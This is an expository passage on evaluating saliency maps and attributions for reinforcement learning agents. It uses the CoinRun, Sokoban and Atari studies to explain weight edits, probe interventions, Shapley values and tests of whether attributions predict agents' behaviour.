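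*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applies the randomization test to reinforcement learning, using 1,000 states from each game. It also compares each map with an inverted copy of the other, in case randomization has only swapped bright and dark areas. But it covers only methods that alter the image, so its results don't show how gradient maps for these agents would perform on the test.

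Passing a randomization test is weak evidence that a gradient identifies a cause. Gradient maps shifted ten pixels to the left would highlight the wrong pixels but still pass, because they would still change when the network's weights were randomized. The test can reject a method, but confirming that a particular feature matters requires changing that feature.

### Blinding the CoinRun agent

The designers of the 2020 CoinRun agent did this by editing its weights. They wanted the agent to stop responding to one kind of hazard, using a direction $v$ that NMF had found from value attributions in layer 2b. They constructed the matrix

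$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of an activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They then built $P$ into the weights of the next layer, so that everything after layer 2b lost access to that direction in every frame. Since each direction was close to a single channel, this was almost the same as disconnecting one channel.

They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the figure had hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws, to see how it would do if it couldn't see them at all.

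| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

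Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left failures at enemies almost unchanged. If the edit had made the agent worse at the game in general, enemies would have killed it more often too. This result is much stronger than the direction swaps in *Saliency as causality*, which were reported without numbers or a comparison. The edit to the enemy direction was a little less precise, since failures at right-moving enemies also rose, but this may be because enemies can turn round.

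The edit caused only about 39% as many extra failures as making buzzsaws invisible to the agent. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, and the designers concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The attribution had therefore found a real but partial cause of the agent's avoidance.

The experiment tests the direction of its attribution scores but not their size. Scores twice or half as large could have led to the same edit and the same table.

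### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues reached a causal conclusion by using the vectors from their linear probes to change what their Sokoban agent planned to do. They did not use attribution, and they avoided saliency maps because these can depend on subjective interpretation.

They built levels with a short route and a slightly longer one. The agent normally takes the short route. To change this, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction they wanted. The edit at each square was simply

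$$g' = g + w_k$$

where $g$ is the cell state at that square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for the chosen answer. They repeated the "never" edits at every step, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

The researchers used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and another 200 to test the route it pushed a box along. As a control, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates for edits to each of the network's three layers.

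| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random vectors diverted the agent about 30% of the time. Their success varied widely between random probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's route. For the box's route, the advantage over random vectors is modest in layer 1 and very large in layer 3.

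These results look quite different from those of Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, whose 2024 edits to a similar network worked about half the time for box directions and rarely for the agent's own direction. Much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a viable alternative route, blocked the usual one, and kept intervening throughout the episode. An intervention that fails in one setting may therefore succeed in another, so a low success rate doesn't prove that the network ignores the information.

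Taufeeque and colleagues later examined the weights connecting the channels that hold the plan and found that the convolutional filters encode how each move changes position. The network extends a plan forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. At an obstacle, a channel takes a negative value, which the same filters pass back along the path. This erases the last few steps so that another route can replace them.

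Reading a network's weights is closely related to computing a gradient. Backpropagation multiplies the weight from one square to the next by factors from the gates and activation functions. A saliency map combines all these factors for a single input, so a closed gate can hide a connection. Reading the weights shows the connection whether or not the network is using it at that moment.

### A belief that barely affected the policy

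*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a blog post, reports a case where a probe worked well but the intervention didn't. Two agents had to reach separate goals at the ends of three corridors on a 9 by 7 grid and were penalized for colliding. Each knew its own goal but had to infer the other's by watching it move. Their network was modified from the one in the Sokoban studies.

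A linear probe on one agent's memory predicted which corridor its partner would choose. Its F1 score rose from 0.344, about chance, at the start to 0.903 by the fifth step. The author then added the probe's vector, scaled to the size of the memory, to the agent's memory during an episode to try to make the agent believe that its partner was heading somewhere else.

The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its longer-term behaviour stayed the same. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, and only 1.35 times as large. The author's explanation is that a probe finds the direction that best predicts the partner's goal, while the policy may use different directions or spread the information across many.

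Gradients could help test this explanation. The projection $w \cdot \nabla_h y$, introduced earlier for ranking directions in the hidden state, measures how sensitive an action's logit $y$ is to changes in the hidden state along the probe's vector $w$. A projection close to zero for every action in many frames would support the idea that the policy barely uses this direction. If the projection were large, the failure would need another explanation, such as later layers cancelling a large change, or the agent correcting its belief when it next sees its partner.

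The blog post also describes an intervention that was hard to interpret despite its clear effect. In the cooking game Overcooked, the author injected a vector for the concept of a dish into an agent whose memory was a flat list of 64 numbers, and the team's score dropped by 20 points. Because the memory had no separate place for each square of the kitchen, the author couldn't tell where the agent now registered a dish, or whether it registered one at all.

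## Whether attributions explain what the agent does

When its designers removed the buzzsaw direction from the 2020 CoinRun agent, it hit buzzsaws far more often, so that feature must have affected its behaviour. Explanations of an agent often go further and state what it is trying to achieve. For the coin, the argument would be:

- A feature inside the network rises when a coin comes into view.
- The feature raises the agent's value estimate.
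- The agent therefore runs to the right in order to reach the coin.

The first two statements can be true even if the third is false. The value estimate doesn't determine the agent's actions, and the coin always appears beside a wall, so the agent may be heading for the wall or just running right. Only the third statement implies that if someone moves the coin, the agent should go to its new position.

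### The relocated coin

In ordinary levels, the 2020 agent has a feature that responds to coins, and coins receive positive value attribution. The group that later moved the coin also ran this published agent in its altered levels. Unless it happened to run into the coin, the agent ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

The group then applied the 2020 attribution tools to the altered levels, where coins generally no longer had positive attributions. One NMF direction had clearly responded to coins in ordinary levels, but in the altered levels coins appeared among the examples for several directions, some of which also had examples showing buzzsaws or coloured ground. The group considered this part of the analysis inconclusive.

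One of the 2020 agent's designers agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had doubts about the attributions. The altered levels came from a later version of CoinRun that doesn't paint velocity squares into the image, so the agent lost its information about speed and also saw coins in unfamiliar places. The group had also chosen its feature directions on the altered levels, which is the problem described earlier.

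He also pointed out that a drop in attribution has two possible explanations. An attribution is roughly an activation $a$ multiplied by an average gradient $g$, so if these change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta g$, the attribution changes by

$$g\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta g + \Delta a\,\Delta g$$

Suppose a coin feature has an activation of 4 and an average gradient of 0.01 in ordinary levels, so its attribution is 0.04. In the altered levels, the attribution is 0.01. The activation may have fallen to 1, which would mean that the early layers detect the coin less well. Or the average gradient may have fallen to 0.0025, which would mean that the later layers make less use of a coin that the early layers still detect. Recording the activation and the gradient separately would distinguish these cases. The designer expected a mixture of both.

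### The critic with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. To test whether the coin raised the critic's value estimate, they compared the average estimate on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

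Comparing images with and without a coin tests the critic more directly than a gradient map does, because the coin's presence varies. Coins could still raise the value in some frames and lower it in others without this showing in the average. But if a coin had consistently raised the critic's value estimate, the average should have been higher with a coin in view.

The gradient maps were less informative. Langosco and colleagues differentiated the value with respect to the pixels, averaged the result over the colour channels, divided each map by its largest absolute score and blurred it. They considered only the size of the scores because the signs were hard to interpret. For example, buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the value. The maps strongly highlighted the end wall in both ordinary and altered levels, and occasionally highlighted the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. They concluded that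 the wall seemed more important to the critic than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

These results don't show that the earlier attributions were wrong. Langosco and colleagues' agents had a different architecture and no velocity squares, so their critics may not have learned what the 2020 agent's critic learned. The 2020 critic may well respond to coins in ordinary levels, but that wouldn't show what its actor responds to.

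### An actor and a critic that disagree

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent's actor and critic can favour different things. They altered the level so that the figure could walk through the wall at the end. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the figure was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had been aiming for the situation that the critic valued most, the figure should have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

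The researchers concluded that the critic had learned to value reaching the wall and the actor had learned to move right. Both lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels. The episode ends when the figure reaches the coin, so the actor never had to learn when to stop, and the critic never had to estimate the value of a position beyond the wall. The test therefore shows a difference between the two that training could not have corrected.

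A saliency map of the value could correctly highlight the wall in this agent and still be a poor explanation of why the figure runs right. To explain an action, the analyst should differentiate the actor's output, taking all the logits into account. If $l_a$ is the logit for action $a$ and $z$ is a feature,

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial l_a}{\partial z} - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\frac{\partial l_b}{\partial z}$$

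Suppose the agent moves right with probability 0.7, jumps with probability 0.2 and moves left with probability 0.1. If a coin feature raises all three logits by 0.5 per unit, the gradient of the log-probability of moving right is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, and the feature has no effect on the choice. If the feature raises only the logit for right, that gradient is $0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. The gradient of the right logit itself is 0.5 in both cases.

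### How often the agent collects the coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with relocated coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels. Without a comparison, this rate could suggest that the agent seeks coins but often fails to reach them.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. The simple policy collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, because many coins lie on or near the figure's path. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. They also show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

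| Policy | Levels in which it collected the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent retrained on an average of two possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Agent retrained on the reward a person selected | 71.70% |

The last two agents use the company's own algorithm, which the paper was written to demonstrate. The algorithm proposed two reward functions that both fitted the training levels, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. For the agent in the last row, a person looked at an example of each and chose the coin reward. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall.

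The baseline of random moves to the right doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the coin, because such moves differ from the trained agent's play in many other ways. Langosco and colleagues used a better comparison, based on how often an agent would collect a coin it couldn't see. Their agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than it would be expected to miss an unseen one, even though it had trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so the coin may have had a small effect on its actions. "Ignores the coin" is a good summary of the agent's behaviour, but it may not be literally true of the network.

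Varying the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This gives the agent an incentive to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, which standard training does not.

Attribution to a single object can also be ambiguous, because the agent may be responding to any of the object's properties. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. A saliency map from training could highlight every pixel of the yellow line without showing whether its colour or its shape attracted the agent.

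In a third game, agents needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. They trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with more keys than chests, they collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. A positive value attribution for a key would have been reasonable during training, since every key led to a reward, but it wouldn't have shown whether the agents would stop collecting keys once they had enough.

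### Actions, value estimates and outcomes

Explaining what an agent does is different from explaining what it achieves or what its critic predicts. Beechey and colleagues separated the three in a framework they introduced in 2023 and extended in 2025. The framework treats the agent's inputs as players in a cooperative game and uses Shapley values to divide the result among them.

Let $v(C)$ be the result when only the inputs in the set $C$ are visible. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which the $n$ inputs could be revealed:

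$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs. The scores add up to the difference between the result with every input visible and the result with none. The explanation differs depending on whether $v$ is the probability of an action, the critic's estimate or the actual return.

In this invented example, a CoinRun figure is approaching a buzzsaw with a coin behind it:

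| Visible to the agent | Probability of jumping | Value estimate | Chance of reaching the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Coin only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Buzzsaw only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| **Coin's Shapley value** | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Buzzsaw's Shapley value** | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.65 |

Seeing the coin adds 0.2 to the value estimate whether or not the buzzsaw is visible, so the coin's Shapley value for that estimate is 0.2. It adds nothing to the other two results. Seeing the buzzsaw lowers the value estimate but greatly improves the outcome, because it lets the agent jump in time. An analyst who saw only the value attributions might conclude that the agent would do better without information about buzzsaws.

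To find out how an input affects the outcome, the analyst has to hide it from the agent and let the game continue. A buzzsaw hidden this way is still in the game and can still kill the figure. A gradient of the value estimate can't replace this test, because it only shows how the critic's estimate would change.

Hiding an input also requires a rule for what the agent does without it. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's behaviour over the situations it normally meets that match the visible inputs. This avoids unrealistic images, but it can't separate inputs that always occur together. For example, the network from the previous section adds 3 points to the value for the coin and subtracts 1 for the wall. In ordinary levels the two always appear together, so the average is +2 whether the coin, the wall or both are visible. If the average with neither visible is about 0, the coin and the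 wall each get a Shapley value of about 1.

A network that adds 1 point for each object would get the same scores. Shapley values calculated this way describe how informative each object is in ordinary play, but they don't predict what either network would do when someone moves the coin.

### Matching rewards instead of actions

Many attribution methods look for the part of an image that an agent needs in order to choose the same action. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that this explains the neural network but not the agent. An agent that steers left by 0.12 instead of 0.15 may avoid an oncoming car equally well, yet a method that matches actions treats the difference as important. Conversely, an agent may move right either to catch one ball or to avoid another, and the reason depends on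 how the game gives rewards.

They therefore trained a second network to produce a mask $m_t$ that keeps the pixels needed to obtain the same reward. If the agent takes action $a_t$ on the full image and $\tilde a_t$ on the masked image, the mask network's reward is

$$\tilde r_t = -D\big(R(s_t, a_t),\, R(s_t, \tilde a_t)\big)$$

where $R$ is the game's reward and $D$ measures the distance between the two results. A mask that kept the whole image would match perfectly, so the full objective also penalizes the mask's size:

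$$J = \mathbb{E}[\tilde r_t] - \alpha \lVert m_t \rVert_1$$

The game provides no gradient from rewards to actions, so Yang and colleagues trained the mask network by reinforcement learning. Their main method makes the comparison over a single action, and they also tried a version that sums rewards over ten steps.

One test used an agent that drives in the Duckietown simulator. Action matching highlighted all three lines on the road: white on the left, yellow in the middle and white on the right. Reward matching usually highlighted only the right-hand line. The researchers then removed the lines one at a time and measured the agent's return over 100 random seeds. Its return stayed about the same without the middle line, fell slightly without the left line and dropped sharply without the right line. For this agent, reward matching was a better guide to which lines good driving depended on.

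The yellow line may still affect the agent's exact steering. Masked images reproduced the original actions more closely when Yang and colleagues added two more yellow lines, and less closely when they removed the yellow line. They describe attention to this line as redundant, but it is redundant only for earning reward. They acknowledge that action matching helps people predict an agent's actions.

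Another of their tests is less convincing. They trained an agent on roads with no yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted the line. They argue that the line can't have influenced this agent's decisions. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training, so the line might have changed the agent's steering when it appeared. Comparing the agent's actions with and without the line would have shown whether it did.

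Reward matching also assumes that the reward represents the agent's goal. That assumption is doubtful for the CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run right. Nearly every action in CoinRun also earns a reward of zero, so in the one-step version a blank mask would match the reward at almost every step, and the penalty on size would favour it.

### Claims drawn from saliency maps

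*Exploratory Not Explanatory* surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of them used maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 such claims in total.

| Kind of map | Claims about what the agent focuses on | Claims that also explain its behaviour | Claims tested by further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the outputs | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blurring or altering part of the image | 11 | 9 | 1 |
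| Masking a whole object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention built into the agent | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One of the untested claims is that RS-Rainbow, the agent with a built-in attention module, recognises dawn and prepares for the next race. Another is that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. The survey calls this kind of claim unfalsifiable, because it's unclear what observation would show that an agent had not made such a mistake.

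Further evidence on the three tested claims came from watching the agent play or changing the game. Rupprecht and colleagues checked the Seaquest agent's failure to surface by watching it play. Other researchers suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had taken in training, and the agent didn't collect it. They also inverted the arrangement of enemy ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left-hand side, which no longer worked.

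*Exploratory Not Explanatory* recommends making such claims testable by stating which objects are salient, what the agent is supposed to have learned about them, and what behaviour results. An experimenter can then change the objects in the game and test whether the claim still holds. The change should preserve whatever the claim is about. For example, moving a tunnel in a wall of bricks still leaves a tunnel, but teleporting the player may change several relevant things at once.

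### Changing objects in Atari games

The survey also tested three claims of this kind using Toybox, a set of Atari games whose state can be edited. The tests used non-recurrent actor-critic agents trained on Breakout and Amidar, and produced gradient maps, blur maps and object maps for each changed state. Object maps measure how much an output changes when an object is covered with the background colour.

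The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim at tunnels. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball bounce behind them and score quickly. The tunnel was highly salient in the original frame. The researchers expected that if the agent had a general notion of a tunnel, the saliency would follow the tunnel when they shifted the bricks sideways. The saliency weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original pattern.

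This is good evidence that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, so the original map couldn't support a claim about tunnels in general. But the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might still aim at tunnels on both sides while using different features for each.

The second claim concerned Amidar, in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers at intervals, holding it constant, and counting down from 3,000. They recorded 50 samples of each over the first 1,000 timesteps.

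All four changes lowered the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, but the size of the drop varied. The saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern under all four. The saliency map therefore correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but it gave almost no indication of which changes would lower the reward most.

Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.29, so saliency accounted for no more than about 8% of the variation in reward. The four correlations for object maps were all weak. The paper's main text describes only one of them as significant, but its appendix lists three as significant.

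The third claim was that the Amidar agent avoids enemies by noticing when they are close. Enemies near the player seemed more salient to people watching the maps. The researchers measured this over 1,000 frames and concluded that saliency and distance had no real relationship. In their appendix, however, all five enemies were somewhat more salient in blur maps when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved enemies towards or away from the player, the correlations were mostly close to zero. Distance itself therefore seems to have had little effect on saliency, and something else that varies during play probably produced the earlier correlations.

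The study concludes that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. Three plausible explanations failed or went beyond the evidence when tested. The study used one type of agent and two games, so it doesn't show how often explanations from maps are wrong. The researchers also warn that repeated changes would work less well on recurrent agents, whose memory would carry over from one change to the next.

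### Agents with a hidden hint

A saliency map can work well when the only question is which part of the image an agent uses. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of hint pixels to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. These pixels showed one group of agents the action that an expert agent was most likely to take, and were random for a control group. Both groups learned to predict the expert's action and reached or exceeded human scores.

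The researchers couldn't tell the agents with useful hints from the others by watching them play. Blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the agents with useful hints responded strongly to the hint pixels. The maps reveal a reliance on hints that the score doesn't show, and an agent that relies on hints would presumably fail without them.

The conditions were unusually favourable for interpreting the highlights. The hint pixels had a fixed place on the screen and contained only one kind of information, so there was little doubt about what a highlight there meant, and the control agents provided a comparison. Greydanus and colleagues don't report removing or scrambling the hints after training, a test that would have measured how much the agents' play depended on them.

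They also tested whether the maps helped people with no experience of such agents. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one trained with useful hints and one control, first without the maps and then with them. They asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
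| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the main information the first agent used. The students all saw both versions in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents twice. But many said they changed their answer because of the highlighted pixels, which suggests that the maps helped.

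### Attention profiles and behaviour

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes predictions from saliency maps and then tests some of them on the agents' behaviour. Instead of judging individual maps by eye, the researchers added up the scores for each object over 50 frames. They first used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the most relevant neurons in the last hidden layer, then traced each one back to the pixels. The profile score for object $o_j$ is

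$$h(o_j) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of frames, $S$ contains the neurons that account for at least 90% of the relevance, $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_j^{(k)}$ is the part of that neuron's relevance that falls on the object. Because the frames stay the same throughout training, a change in the profile must come from a change in the network.

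The researchers compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. Early in training, all of the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before their play had noticeably improved. Agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn from stored past experience, ended with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, while those trained with two actor-critic algorithms, A2C and PPO, ended with about 20%.

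This suggested that changing the bricks would affect DQN and QR-DQN more. The researchers recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

It approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, meaning these agents lost almost all their reward, and stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The profiles had correctly indicated which groups of agents would be vulnerable to a change in the bricks.

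The four algorithms also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that attention to the bricks caused the failures. The comparison is about how the agents cope with a new colour, which is a narrower question than what they are trying to do.

Another experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press one of four buttons. The agents attended more to signals from the arm's joints and muscles than to the image, perhaps because the buttons never moved and the agents could memorise their positions. New agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres attended significantly more to the buttons, but scored much lower, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. This change in attention is consistent with the original agents relying on fixed positions, but testing them with moved buttons would have shown more directly whether they did.

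The researchers came closest to testing a goal with a modified version of Pong. One group of agents trained with a second ball that had no effect on the reward. Another group earned rewards from both balls, including one each time the second ball bounced off the paddle. The first group ended up paying most attention to the original ball, and the second group to the new one. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each group 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball they had paid more attention to, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change their preference.

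The first group still paid some attention to the unrewarded ball and sometimes chose to hit it, which the reward alone wouldn't have predicted. The main findings also held when the researchers used plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, or blur maps. The researchers still state that attention profiles alone can't establish whether the agent uses a feature. The evidence about the agents' goals here came from making them choose. A similar test in CoinRun could start the figure between the coin and the end wall, with the coin on its left, and record which way it runs.
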